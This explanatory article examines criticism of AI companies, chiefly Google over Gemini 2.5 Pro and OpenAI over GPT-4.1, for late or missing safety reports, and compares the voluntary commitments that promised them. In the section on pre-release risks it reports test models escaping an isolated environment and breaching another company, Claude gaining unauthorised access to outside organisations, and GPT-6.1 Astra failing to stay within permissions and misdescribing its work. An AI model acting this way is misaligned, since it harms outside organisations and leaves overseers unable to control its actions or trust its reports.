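# Criticism of frontier AI models released without safety reports, 2024–2026

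## What safety reports are and what companies had promised to publish

Companies that build advanced AI models usually publish a safety report with each major release, describing the model, the safety tests they ran and the risks they found. Google calls its reports model cards, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, call theirs system cards. Between 2024 and 2026, several leading companies released powerful models with a late report, a thin one or none. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published any report. OpenAI issued none for GPT-4.1, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 without one, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. Researchers, journalists, campaigners and 60 UK parliamentarians objected.

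The critics relied mainly on the companies' own promises, because laws requiring this kind of disclosure came later. The strength of their criticism therefore depends a good deal on what a safety report normally contains and how those promises were worded.

### What a system card contains

Anthropic's system cards are long, so one of them shows most of what a safety report can contain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a new model in the company's Opus line, is dated 22 September 2026. It begins with capabilities: how well the model writes code, operates a computer, reasons about mathematics and science, and carries out long professional tasks. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on many tests. Three weeks earlier, the company had called those two its most capable model in their own *System Card* (2026). This matters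 for safety because a model that equals the strongest one on the market may need the same precautions.

The dangerous-capability evaluations come next, and test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Anthropic measures the results against thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for severe risks. The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for models that could help make existing weapons, and CB-2, for models that could help make novel ones. Anthropic places Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It says the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so it cannot readily replace scarce human experts. On AI research, the company says its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of its development work that it could attribute to AI. Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1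 on every cyberattack test in the card, but Anthropic sees no sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities.

The card also describes the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. For cyber requests, Anthropic chose a wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) while it improves its filters, which means more harmless requests are blocked for now. The card also includes unflattering findings that a product announcement would probably leave out. In long conversations, the model did worse than its predecessor on surveillance and influence operations. In one set of security tasks, run without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested.

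Most of these results come from the developer's own staff, so testing by outsiders carries special weight. Anthropic says that outside tests of Opus 5.5's AI research ability agreed with its own conclusion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers that had access to a later Anthropic model before release. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government body that does the same work. It tests models from companies on both sides of the Atlantic, and whether Google had given it Gemini 2.5 Pro became a separate dispute.

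Last, a system card explains the decision to release. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 says it will "outline the reasoning behind its release" as well as report the tests. This gives outsiders a stated judgement to dispute, using the developer's own evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the card for Mythos 5.2 and accepted Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons. He rejected its judgement that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, citing a METR estimate that AI was already accelerating such work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He also complained that Anthropic never specified what biological score would have crossed the line. Even a very full report can therefore leave the crucial judgement hard to check.

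### From model cards to system cards

The practice began with much smaller models and a concern about bias. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each trained model they release. Its nine authors, eight of whom gave Google addresses, presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Such errors had been discovered only after the products were in use.

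The proposed card has nine sections: basic model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The card centres on results broken down by group, for instance by age and sex together, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result for some people. Mitchell and her co-authors wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

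The paper that introduced model cards supports the later critics on timing but gives companies some latitude on content. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the card to accompany the release, because people choosing a model need the information before they use it. They listed policymakers and people affected by the model among the card's readers, along with engineers. But they said a company need not "reveal proprietary training techniques", and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide. They described their list of sections as adaptable and incomplete.

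A smile detector has one purpose, so a tester can check it against a set of labelled photographs. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of uses to test, and by 2023 developers also had to consider whether it might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023 and one for GPT-4o in August 2024, and in both it reported testers' attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The word "system" covers the safeguards as well as the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model with two sets of safeguards, and what a member of the public can get out of it depends on the safeguards as much as on the model. People use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. For instance, the list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a change from "model card" to "system card" on one page,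 but a few lines later it refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

Safety reports have changed even more in length than in content. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) recorded a concern that such documents serve engineers and regulators better than people affected by a model's outputs, which greater length does not address. Reports can also be short when little has changed. OpenAI published its December 2025 report on GPT-5.2 as an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, saying that its safety approach was largely the same as before.

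Companies can correct a safety report after publishing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections to figure labels and to the account of one result, made two days after the card came out in June. This weakens the excuse that a report is not quite finished enough to publish on the day of a model's release.

### The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code

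The first of the three promises dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not among them. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the sixth of its eight commitments deals with reports. The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". It sets out what the reports should include:

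- the safety evaluations, with dangerous capabilities among them "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose";
- any serious weaknesses that bear on which uses the model is suited to;
- a discussion of the model's effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias";
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find out whether it is fit for deployment.

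Under the first commitment the companies also agreed to disclose their safety procedures in these reports.

"Within scope" refers to a clause that limits the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every leading model from 2025 on, since most of them easily surpass GPT-4. If it means the release date, the promise covers only models more powerful than any other available at the time. In the *Fortune* article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope. The model would qualify under the July 2023 reading, and probably under the other as well if Google was right that it led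 common benchmarks.

The commitments set no deadline for publishing a report. In the introduction, however, the White House writes that companies must make sure their products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and it counts publishing the results of risk assessments as part of that duty. Critics can fairly argue from this passage that the report should come before the product. Companies can answer that the passage states a general principle, and that the sixth commitment, which covers reports, does not specify timing. The critics' reading seems to fit the purpose of the promise better, because the sixth commitment starts from the idea that users should understand the systems they use, and a report published a month after release leaves them without that information for the first month.

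The commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted at the time. The companies said they intended to be bound until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That condition does not depend on who is president, so the change of administration in January 2025 did not by itself release them.

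In October 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under its third action, developers should publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems" and keep them up to date. The suggested contents closely follow the White House list, with risks to human rights and privacy added. The code is looser than the White House text because its list of contents follows the words "for example", so a developer could leave an item out without departing from the code. It is also broader, because it doesn't require that a model surpass the existing frontier.

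The code is guidance that organisations may endorse. Nolan and Kahn report that Google was among the companies that committed to comply with it. A year later, the G7 was still working out how to monitor compliance. Its *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes asking the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to find ways of tracking how companies applied the code.

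### The Seoul commitments

The third promise covered more companies. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and, this time, xAI, along with companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. More joined later, and the UK government added them to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, welcomed the commitments as proof that the major companies "agree on basic safety standards". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected them to help the public judge whether each company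 was doing enough.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, comes closest to promising safety reports in a clause before the numbered paragraphs. The companies affirm their commitment to "current best practices", one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Those words repeat the heading of the sixth White House commitment from 2023. The Seoul text leaves out the promise under that heading to publish a report for each significant release, along with the list of what the reports should contain.

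The omission allows two readings. On the stricter one, "current best practices" means what leading companies were doing in May 2024, when publishing a system card for a major model was already common. On the more lenient one, a blog post or developer documentation is enough to report a model's capabilities and limitations. The stricter reading fits the history better, since the eight practices on the Seoul list match the eight White House commitments one by one, but a company could still adopt the lenient one.

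Three of the numbered paragraphs are relevant to disclosure. In paragraph I, the companies promise to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems" at every stage, explicitly including the period before deployment. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments.

In paragraph VII, the companies commit to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)", which includes the risk assessments in paragraph I. They may withhold information if disclosing it would make the risks worse, or if it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Commercial sensitivity alone is therefore not enough, and a company must weigh it against the benefit to society, although the text includes no process for reviewing that decision. Companies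 should still give "trusted actors", including home governments, more detailed information that they cannot publish, again "as appropriate". Read literally, the exception applies only to paragraph VII, and the earlier clause on reporting capabilities and limitations has no exception.

In paragraph VIII, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company can keep this promise by disclosing that it used no outside testers, but probably not by leaving the subject out.

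The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This includes a model that only equals its best rivals, whereas the White House wording requires a model to surpass the frontier. A home government is "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered", which for Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI is the United States. UK AISI could be one of the outside evaluators or trusted actors in the text, but the commitments give it no right of its own to access an American company's model. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had let the institute test earlier Gemini models, but its spokesperson did not answer when they asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro. UK parliamentarians and Google later disagreed about whether that silence,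 or the late report, broke the Seoul commitments.

| | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More powerful than the current frontier | The most advanced AI systems | Equal to or better than the most advanced models |
| Occasion for a report | Each new significant public release | Each new significant release | Not stated |
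| Contents | Four topics that a report "should include" | Similar topics, as examples | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses |
| Grounds for withholding | Dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish | None in the action on reports | Added risk, or disproportionate loss of commercial secrets (paragraph VII only) |
| Deadline for a report | None | None | None |

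The only date in the Seoul text is the deadline for safety frameworks, which each company was to publish by the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. A framework is a company's general plan for handling severe risks, while a safety report gives the findings for a particular model. Under the text, a company has to assess a model before deploying it, but can delay publishing the findings indefinitely without contradicting any sentence in it.

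The three texts leave the content of reports almost as open. The White House text requires the most, and a company that left out adversarial testing altogether would clearly depart from it. But none of the three specifies how much a report must contain on any topic, whether it must give scores or only conclusions, or whether it must describe the tests well enough for an outsider to judge them. Either a single paragraph on each of the White House topics or a 319-page report would satisfy the wording of the most demanding promise.

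## When a model counts as released: Gemini 2.5 Pro and late reports

None of the three promises set a deadline for safety reports, which led to a public dispute in spring 2025. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to outside users on 25 March and published its first report on the model 22 days later. A Google executive said the model was still an "experimental" release and that Google would publish the report at the production launch. Whether that excuses the delay depends on what counts as a release. The release date could be anything from a model's first use inside the company to the day the company declares it finished.

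### From experimental release to general availability

Kavukcuoglu (2025), chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, announced the model in *Gemini 2.5*. He called it Google's most intelligent model and wrote that the experimental version led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Developers could use it that day in Google AI Studio, a website for trying and building on Google's models, and subscribers could use it in Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the Gemini app. The post gave scores for mathematics, science and coding, but no results from safety tests.

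Four days later, Google opened the model to all users of the free app. The Gemini team wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, 2025). Free users had tighter usage limits than subscribers, who could also give the model much longer inputs, according to Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available*. TIME put the number of free users at hundreds of millions.

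On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch the next day that the model had no report because it was an experimental release. Google uses such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before its production launch. Doshi said Google would publish a model card at that launch, with the safety tests it had already run. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025), published on 4 April, listed making the experimental model "available to all Gemini users" among the month's achievements.

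Google published the first model card on 16 April, under the new name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson calling any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The card had only a brief section on safety, and critics called it thin. On 28 April, 34 days after the launch, Google added 17 pages with details of specific evaluations, according to TIME.

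Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) announced on 17 June that the model was "generally available and stable". The full technical report, also titled *Gemini 2.5* (Google, 2025), covers the whole family of models. Google's own announcement of the stable versions, *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, referred readers to the company's latest technical report.

### Whether the "experimental" label excuses the delay

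Doshi's explanation is partly right. Users could tell from the label that the model might change, and 9to5Google lists upgrades in May and early June before the stable version. A company that expects to replace a model within weeks also has some reason to save its fullest report for the version it will keep.

The claim that the release was limited is much weaker. Google had given the model to all its free users five days before Doshi's interview was published. The usage limits restricted how much each person could use the model, but not who could use it. They may have made large-scale misuse harder, but they would have done little to stop someone who needed only a few dangerous answers.

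The two model cards also show that Google documented the model before it was finished. The first, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), reports benchmark tests that Google's staff ran on the version dated 25 March. A footnote in the 9 May update, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), says that the model previously named "Preview" was in fact "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". PauseAI, the campaign group behind the parliamentarians' letter, had already described the two as essentially the same model in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google therefore renamed the model between 25 March and 16 April without changing it, so the model's experimental status can't explain why a card was possible on 16 April but not on 25 March. Unfinished tests, unfinished writing or a decision to wait could each explain it.

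If Google had followed Doshi's rule strictly, it could also have left the March version without a report, despite having offered it to hundreds of millions of people. That version never became generally available, and the stable June version was identical to the 5 June preview. A report published only at the production launch could therefore have described a model that nobody outside Google had used in April. Google avoided this by publishing the card in April, two months earlier than its own explanation seemed to call for.

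### General availability, public access and limited access

General availability is when a company declares a model stable and ready for ordinary commercial use. By this definition, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, so the first card was two months early and the technical report was on time. Nolan (2025) wrote in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the technical report came months after the release of the full version. That is true only if the count begins in March, which makes the report about three months late.

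This definition's main weakness is that it lets the company choose when a model counts as released. The company could leave a popular model in preview for a year and owe no report during that time. The definition also fits badly with the White House commitments, which tie reports to "public releases" and do not require the released model to be in its final form.

Nolan reports that in August 2025 the 60 UK parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. They wrote that calling such a model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". Outsiders can usually check this date because they can see when a model appears in an app. The definition also fits the purpose of a safety report, since the public is exposed to a model as soon as people can use it, whatever the company calls it.

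Whether a safety report was late can depend on how widely a model must be available to count as released. The choice matters little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first model card was 22 days late counting from 25 March, when subscribers and developers got the model, or 18 days late counting from 29 March, when everyone did. For OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, the safety report was late only if the initial release to Pro subscribers counts. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) is dated 2 February and offered the tool only to those subscribers. The system card came out on 25 February. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI extended the tool that same day from Pro users, who paid $200 a month, to Plus users, who paid $20.

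OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that the company tested the tool before the Pro launch and ran further tests before widening access. OpenAI seems to have timed the card to the wider release. This staging is more defensible than Google's, since the first group of users really was smaller and OpenAI used the interval for more testing. But anyone willing to pay $200 could use Deep Research from the first day, including people with bad intentions, so 2 February is probably the better release date.

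A company can also release a model inside a product before launching it under its own name. Deep Research ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI didn't launch separately until 16 April. A rule that applied only to named models would have required nothing about o3 in February, even though the public was already using a version of it. OpenAI avoided that gap by publishing a system card for Deep Research.

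A stricter definition would count any access by outsiders, even if a company gives the model only to selected organisations. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that Google supplies to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. The public can't use it, but its users could cause serious damage through a mistake or a leak. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 while keeping the model from the public. A rule based on public access would not have required that card, so Anthropic did more in this case than the parliamentarians asked of Google.

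Taken literally, however, the stricter definition would make external testing difficult, because independent evaluators are outsiders too, and a developer can't publish their findings before letting them use the model. The launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also raise this problem. Kavukcuoglu wrote on 25 March that the model had debuted in first place on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. People outside Google had presumably compared its answers before that day. A workable version of the rule would exempt testing and apply once outsiders begin to use a model for their own purposes.

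### How late the reports were

The table counts from the first day on which members of the public could use each model, including those who had to pay.

| Model and report | Public access | Report published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, system card | May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | About 10 to 14 weeks |
| Deep Research, system card | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
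| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed evaluations | 25 March 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 34 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, technical report | 25 March 2025 | June 2025 | About 12 to 14 weeks |

TIME reports a 22-day delay for Deep Research, one day shorter than OpenAI's own dates indicate. McKay's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* places GPT-4o's public release in May, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated August. At launch, OpenAI said only that the model scored no higher than "medium" in any risk category, without giving a rating for each.

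Google's case stands out for its combination of a very large audience, a claim to have the leading model and an argument that no report was due yet. Google was not the first company to publish late, nor the slowest to publish something.

### What a late report costs

A late report reaches many people after they have chosen the model, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to avoid. A business can build a product on a new model within three weeks and is unlikely to start again when the model card appears. The delay matters little to a casual chatbot user but more to a hospital or a bank, though such customers can also run their own tests or wait.

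When a report is late, outsiders also can't question the decision to release while it is still easy to change. The cyberattack findings for Gemini 2.5 Pro are an example. Google defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added protections. It also sets alert thresholds well below those levels. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before its next round of tests will not reach the critical level. Google used this reasoning in the May card, writing that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 gave it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

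In Google's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. Google responded by planning to test more often and speed up work on protections. Outsiders learned about the model's improvement in hacking only from the detailed evaluations of 28 April, 34 days after its public release. The delay probably did not conceal a reason to withdraw the model, since it stayed below the critical level. But outsiders couldn't know that at the time, and people who defend computer networks could have used the warning.

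Critics also treated the delay as evidence about the tests themselves. Kahn and Nolan reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the late and sparse first card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of holding back results until the model reached all its users. He had no direct evidence for either, and the second fits poorly with the model's having already reached all free users.

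Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or a plane brought to market with its safety left for later. The comparison supports testing before release, which Google says it did. It supports publishing the report on the day of release only if the public should not have to trust a developer's unpublished tests. Regulators can check a car or plane manufacturer's work even when the public can't. No regulator could do the same for Google, so the missing report mattered more than the comparison alone suggests.

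### Unpublished tests and rushed tests

Google's best defense is that it tested the model before release, even though it had not yet published a report. Its spokesperson said in early April that the company had completed both development tests and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model's development team carry out. In the first model card, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release", including tests under its safety framework. It also wrote that an internal council had reviewed the results of the assurance evaluations and decided on the release. If these statements are accurate, Google had reviewed test results before releasing the model, though the public lacked information for three weeks.

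The two versions of the model card don't show whether Google ran its dangerous-capability evaluations on Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March or relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0 until later. The 9 May version drops the words "prior to release" from the sentence about evaluations, though this may be ordinary editing. It also moves the framework tests to their own section, which cites the tests of Gemini 2.0 as the reason for Google's confidence and gives no date for the tests of Gemini 2.5.

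This uncertainty weakens the reply, because both possibilities are awkward for Google. If the tests were complete, Google could have summarised the results on the day of launch and chose not to. If they were incomplete, people were using the model before Google had finished checking it for the most serious dangers. That would be a greater concern than the late report, since Google had promised in Seoul to assess risks before deployment.

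With a same-day deadline and a fixed launch date, staff might hurry the evaluations or spend the last weeks writing up old results instead of looking for new problems. A company might also drop the slowest tests, which may be the most informative. A one-month grace period would relieve much of this pressure. Google's first card would have met that deadline with about a week to spare, but the detailed evaluations would have missed it by a few days.

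This objection is stronger for a full report than for a summary. A company needs at least a summary of the dangerous-capability results to decide on a release, so publishing one that day should take little extra work. A polished report with every method and comparison takes longer, and a month for that seems reasonable. Companies also control their launch dates, so a team that has too little time for both the tests and the report can ask for a later launch, although competition makes that request harder to grant.

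The parliamentarians asked Google for a set timeline for future reports, which leaves room for a compromise of this kind. Google could have announced in March that a report would follow within a month, or explained that it tests its strongest model every few months rather than testing each version from scratch. Either statement would have given the public a standard for judging the delay. Instead, the company called the report "forthcoming" and gave no date.

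### Risks before any public release

Another objection is that public release is the wrong point from which to judge whether a report is late. A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before customers do, with fewer restrictions, and may give it access to the company's computers. If most of the danger comes from this internal use, a report published on launch day is already too late, and a further three-week delay is the smaller problem.

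Events in 2026 made this objection more persuasive. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two models OpenAI was testing over the summer broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders without any customer using it, although they happened in testing and so are not evidence about how a company's staff use models day to day.

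OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case for a rule based on release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release the model to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The problems were in staying within its permissions and in how it described its work to users. Jain added that it was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and that there was a trade-off between the two qualities.

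Since OpenAI cancelled the release, it would not have to publish a report under a rule based on general availability or public access. Yet outsiders could learn a lot from the tests of a model that its own developer judged unfit for release. A rule based on internal deployment would require a report if OpenAI's staff were already using the model in their work. It would also remove an odd effect of the other definitions, which is that the public learns less about models that fail a company's checks than about models that pass.

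Such a rule would be hard to apply to every model. Developers train many versions that never become products, and outsiders can't see when staff begin to use one. Shao cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google discarded several internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on its smaller models. Full reports on all of them would take up a lot of safety researchers' time and tell the public little. Regular reports on the strongest models in use inside a company would be more practical. Google made a limited promise of this kind in its first card, which said it planned separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences".

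The risk from internal deployment is therefore a good reason to publish additional reports, but a poor one for publishing late. A company can regularly publish findings about the models its staff use and still describe each public model when people get access to it. The promises of 2023 and 2024 also directly concern public models, whatever share of the total risk those models carry.

### Google's releases after March 2025

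Google reported faster on the next version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the 6 May upgrade with a card, which it updated three days later. In the updated card, Google reports that it reran some of its cybersecurity evaluations, because the March version had reached the alert threshold in that area, and relied on the March results for the other severe risks. This is a sensible way to report quickly when a model changes only a little, and it suggests that a company can release models often and still report promptly.

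A full technical report, however, was to come only once per model family, after the family became generally available. Bankston warned on X, Kahn and Nolan reported, that this might leave specialised versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, without published evaluations of their own. Developers make such versions by training a model further, which can markedly change its behaviour. In September 2026, Google offered a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash to selected organisations.

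The pace of releases has also made delays matter more. Google released four Flash models, the smallest and fastest in its range, between May and early September 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed Gemini 3.7 Flash by only three weeks, according to Shao. At that pace, a model card published 22 days after its model, as the first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro was, would appear when the next model was already available.

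## Which models are owed a report: GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

Google accepted that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a safety report and argued only about when it was due. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. The White House and Seoul promises cover only frontier models, so if OpenAI was right, neither applied to GPT-4.1, and critics could appeal to little beyond the company's past practice.

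### The launch and the first objections

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* presents GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At first OpenAI offered them only through its API, which lets developers build its models into their own software. The company said they outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board", with the largest gains in coding and following instructions. It also said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July because GPT-4.1 matched or beat it on many important tasks at a much lower cost. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5, so developers who switched to GPT-4.1 moved to a model without one.

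Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer, wrote the next day that he did not want to overreact but found the missing report "a little concerning". He valued system cards for their transparency even though they give an imperfect picture. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* contrasted GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's earlier fine-tuned models (existing models trained further), which had come with safety reports.

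Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had a narrower complaint. OpenAI had just revised its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, and Adler believed the company had backed away from a commitment to test fine-tuned models. In a post that CyberScoop quotes, he allowed that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary, and he thought withdrawing a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it. But he wanted OpenAI to say clearly that it had withdrawn this one. Earlier in April, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had criticized OpenAI over reports that it was shortening its safety tests. Her criticism was not about GPT-4.1, but it helps explain why a missing report aroused suspicion.

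When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to explain its policy, a spokesperson pointed to two documents. One was the new Preparedness Framework, which focuses on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards do not cover. That passage covers which models need a fresh assessment of severe risks, but not what OpenAI should publish about the others. The new framework may not have been in force when GPT-4.1 was released, because OpenAI described the launch of its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini two days later as the first under the new version.

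In the other document, a 2023 blog post, OpenAI said it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House commitments use the same phrase, and GPT-4.1 falls outside them only if "current" refers to the date of each release rather than July 2023. On that reading, a company can avoid reporting on most of the models people use, as long as a stronger model is on the market.

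### Heidecke's argument

OpenAI gave a fuller defence on 14 May 2025, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, posted a thread on X, which McKay, in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, quotes. Heidecke wrote that GPT-4.1 built on the safety work for GPT-4o and performed "at parity" with it on OpenAI's standard safety tests. It introduced no new ways of interacting with the model, he added, and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". Together with OpenAI's earlier explanation, this amounts to the following argument:

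1. o3 and o4-mini are stronger than GPT-4.1.
2. A model weaker than those already assessed adds no new severe risk.
3. OpenAI therefore owes no safety report on GPT-4.1.

The claim about strength is broadly right. OpenAI's launch figures leave out o3 but include two older reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 |
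|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 74.3% | 87.3% | 36.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 69.5% |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 38.3% | 44.9% | 39.9% | 43.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 49.3% | 38.0% |
| Aider polyglot, whole files (coding exercises) | 51.6% | 64.6% | 66.7% | Not given |

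GPT-4.1 trails both reasoning models by a wide margin in mathematics and science. But it beats them at repairing software, even counting the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out because they would not run on its systems as failures. OpenAI also claimed that it set a new record on questions about long videos. A model can therefore be weaker overall and still lead in a particular skill. This matters because severe risks tend to come from particular skills. Someone planning a cyberattack, for example, cares more about a model's coding than its mathematics. These figures don't show whether GPT-4.1 was better than o3 at any particular skill.

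The comparison with o3 also has a small timing problem, because nobody outside OpenAI could have checked it on the day GPT-4.1 launched. The public could then use o3 only in an early version inside Deep Research, and OpenAI had not yet published o3's system card. The comparison was fair by the time Heidecke made it in May.

### Whether a weaker model can add risk

OpenAI's best evidence that GPT-4.1 added no new severe risk comes from tests of two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI concluded that both fell below its "High" threshold in all three categories it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. If o3 did not reach that threshold, GPT-4.1 very probably would not either.

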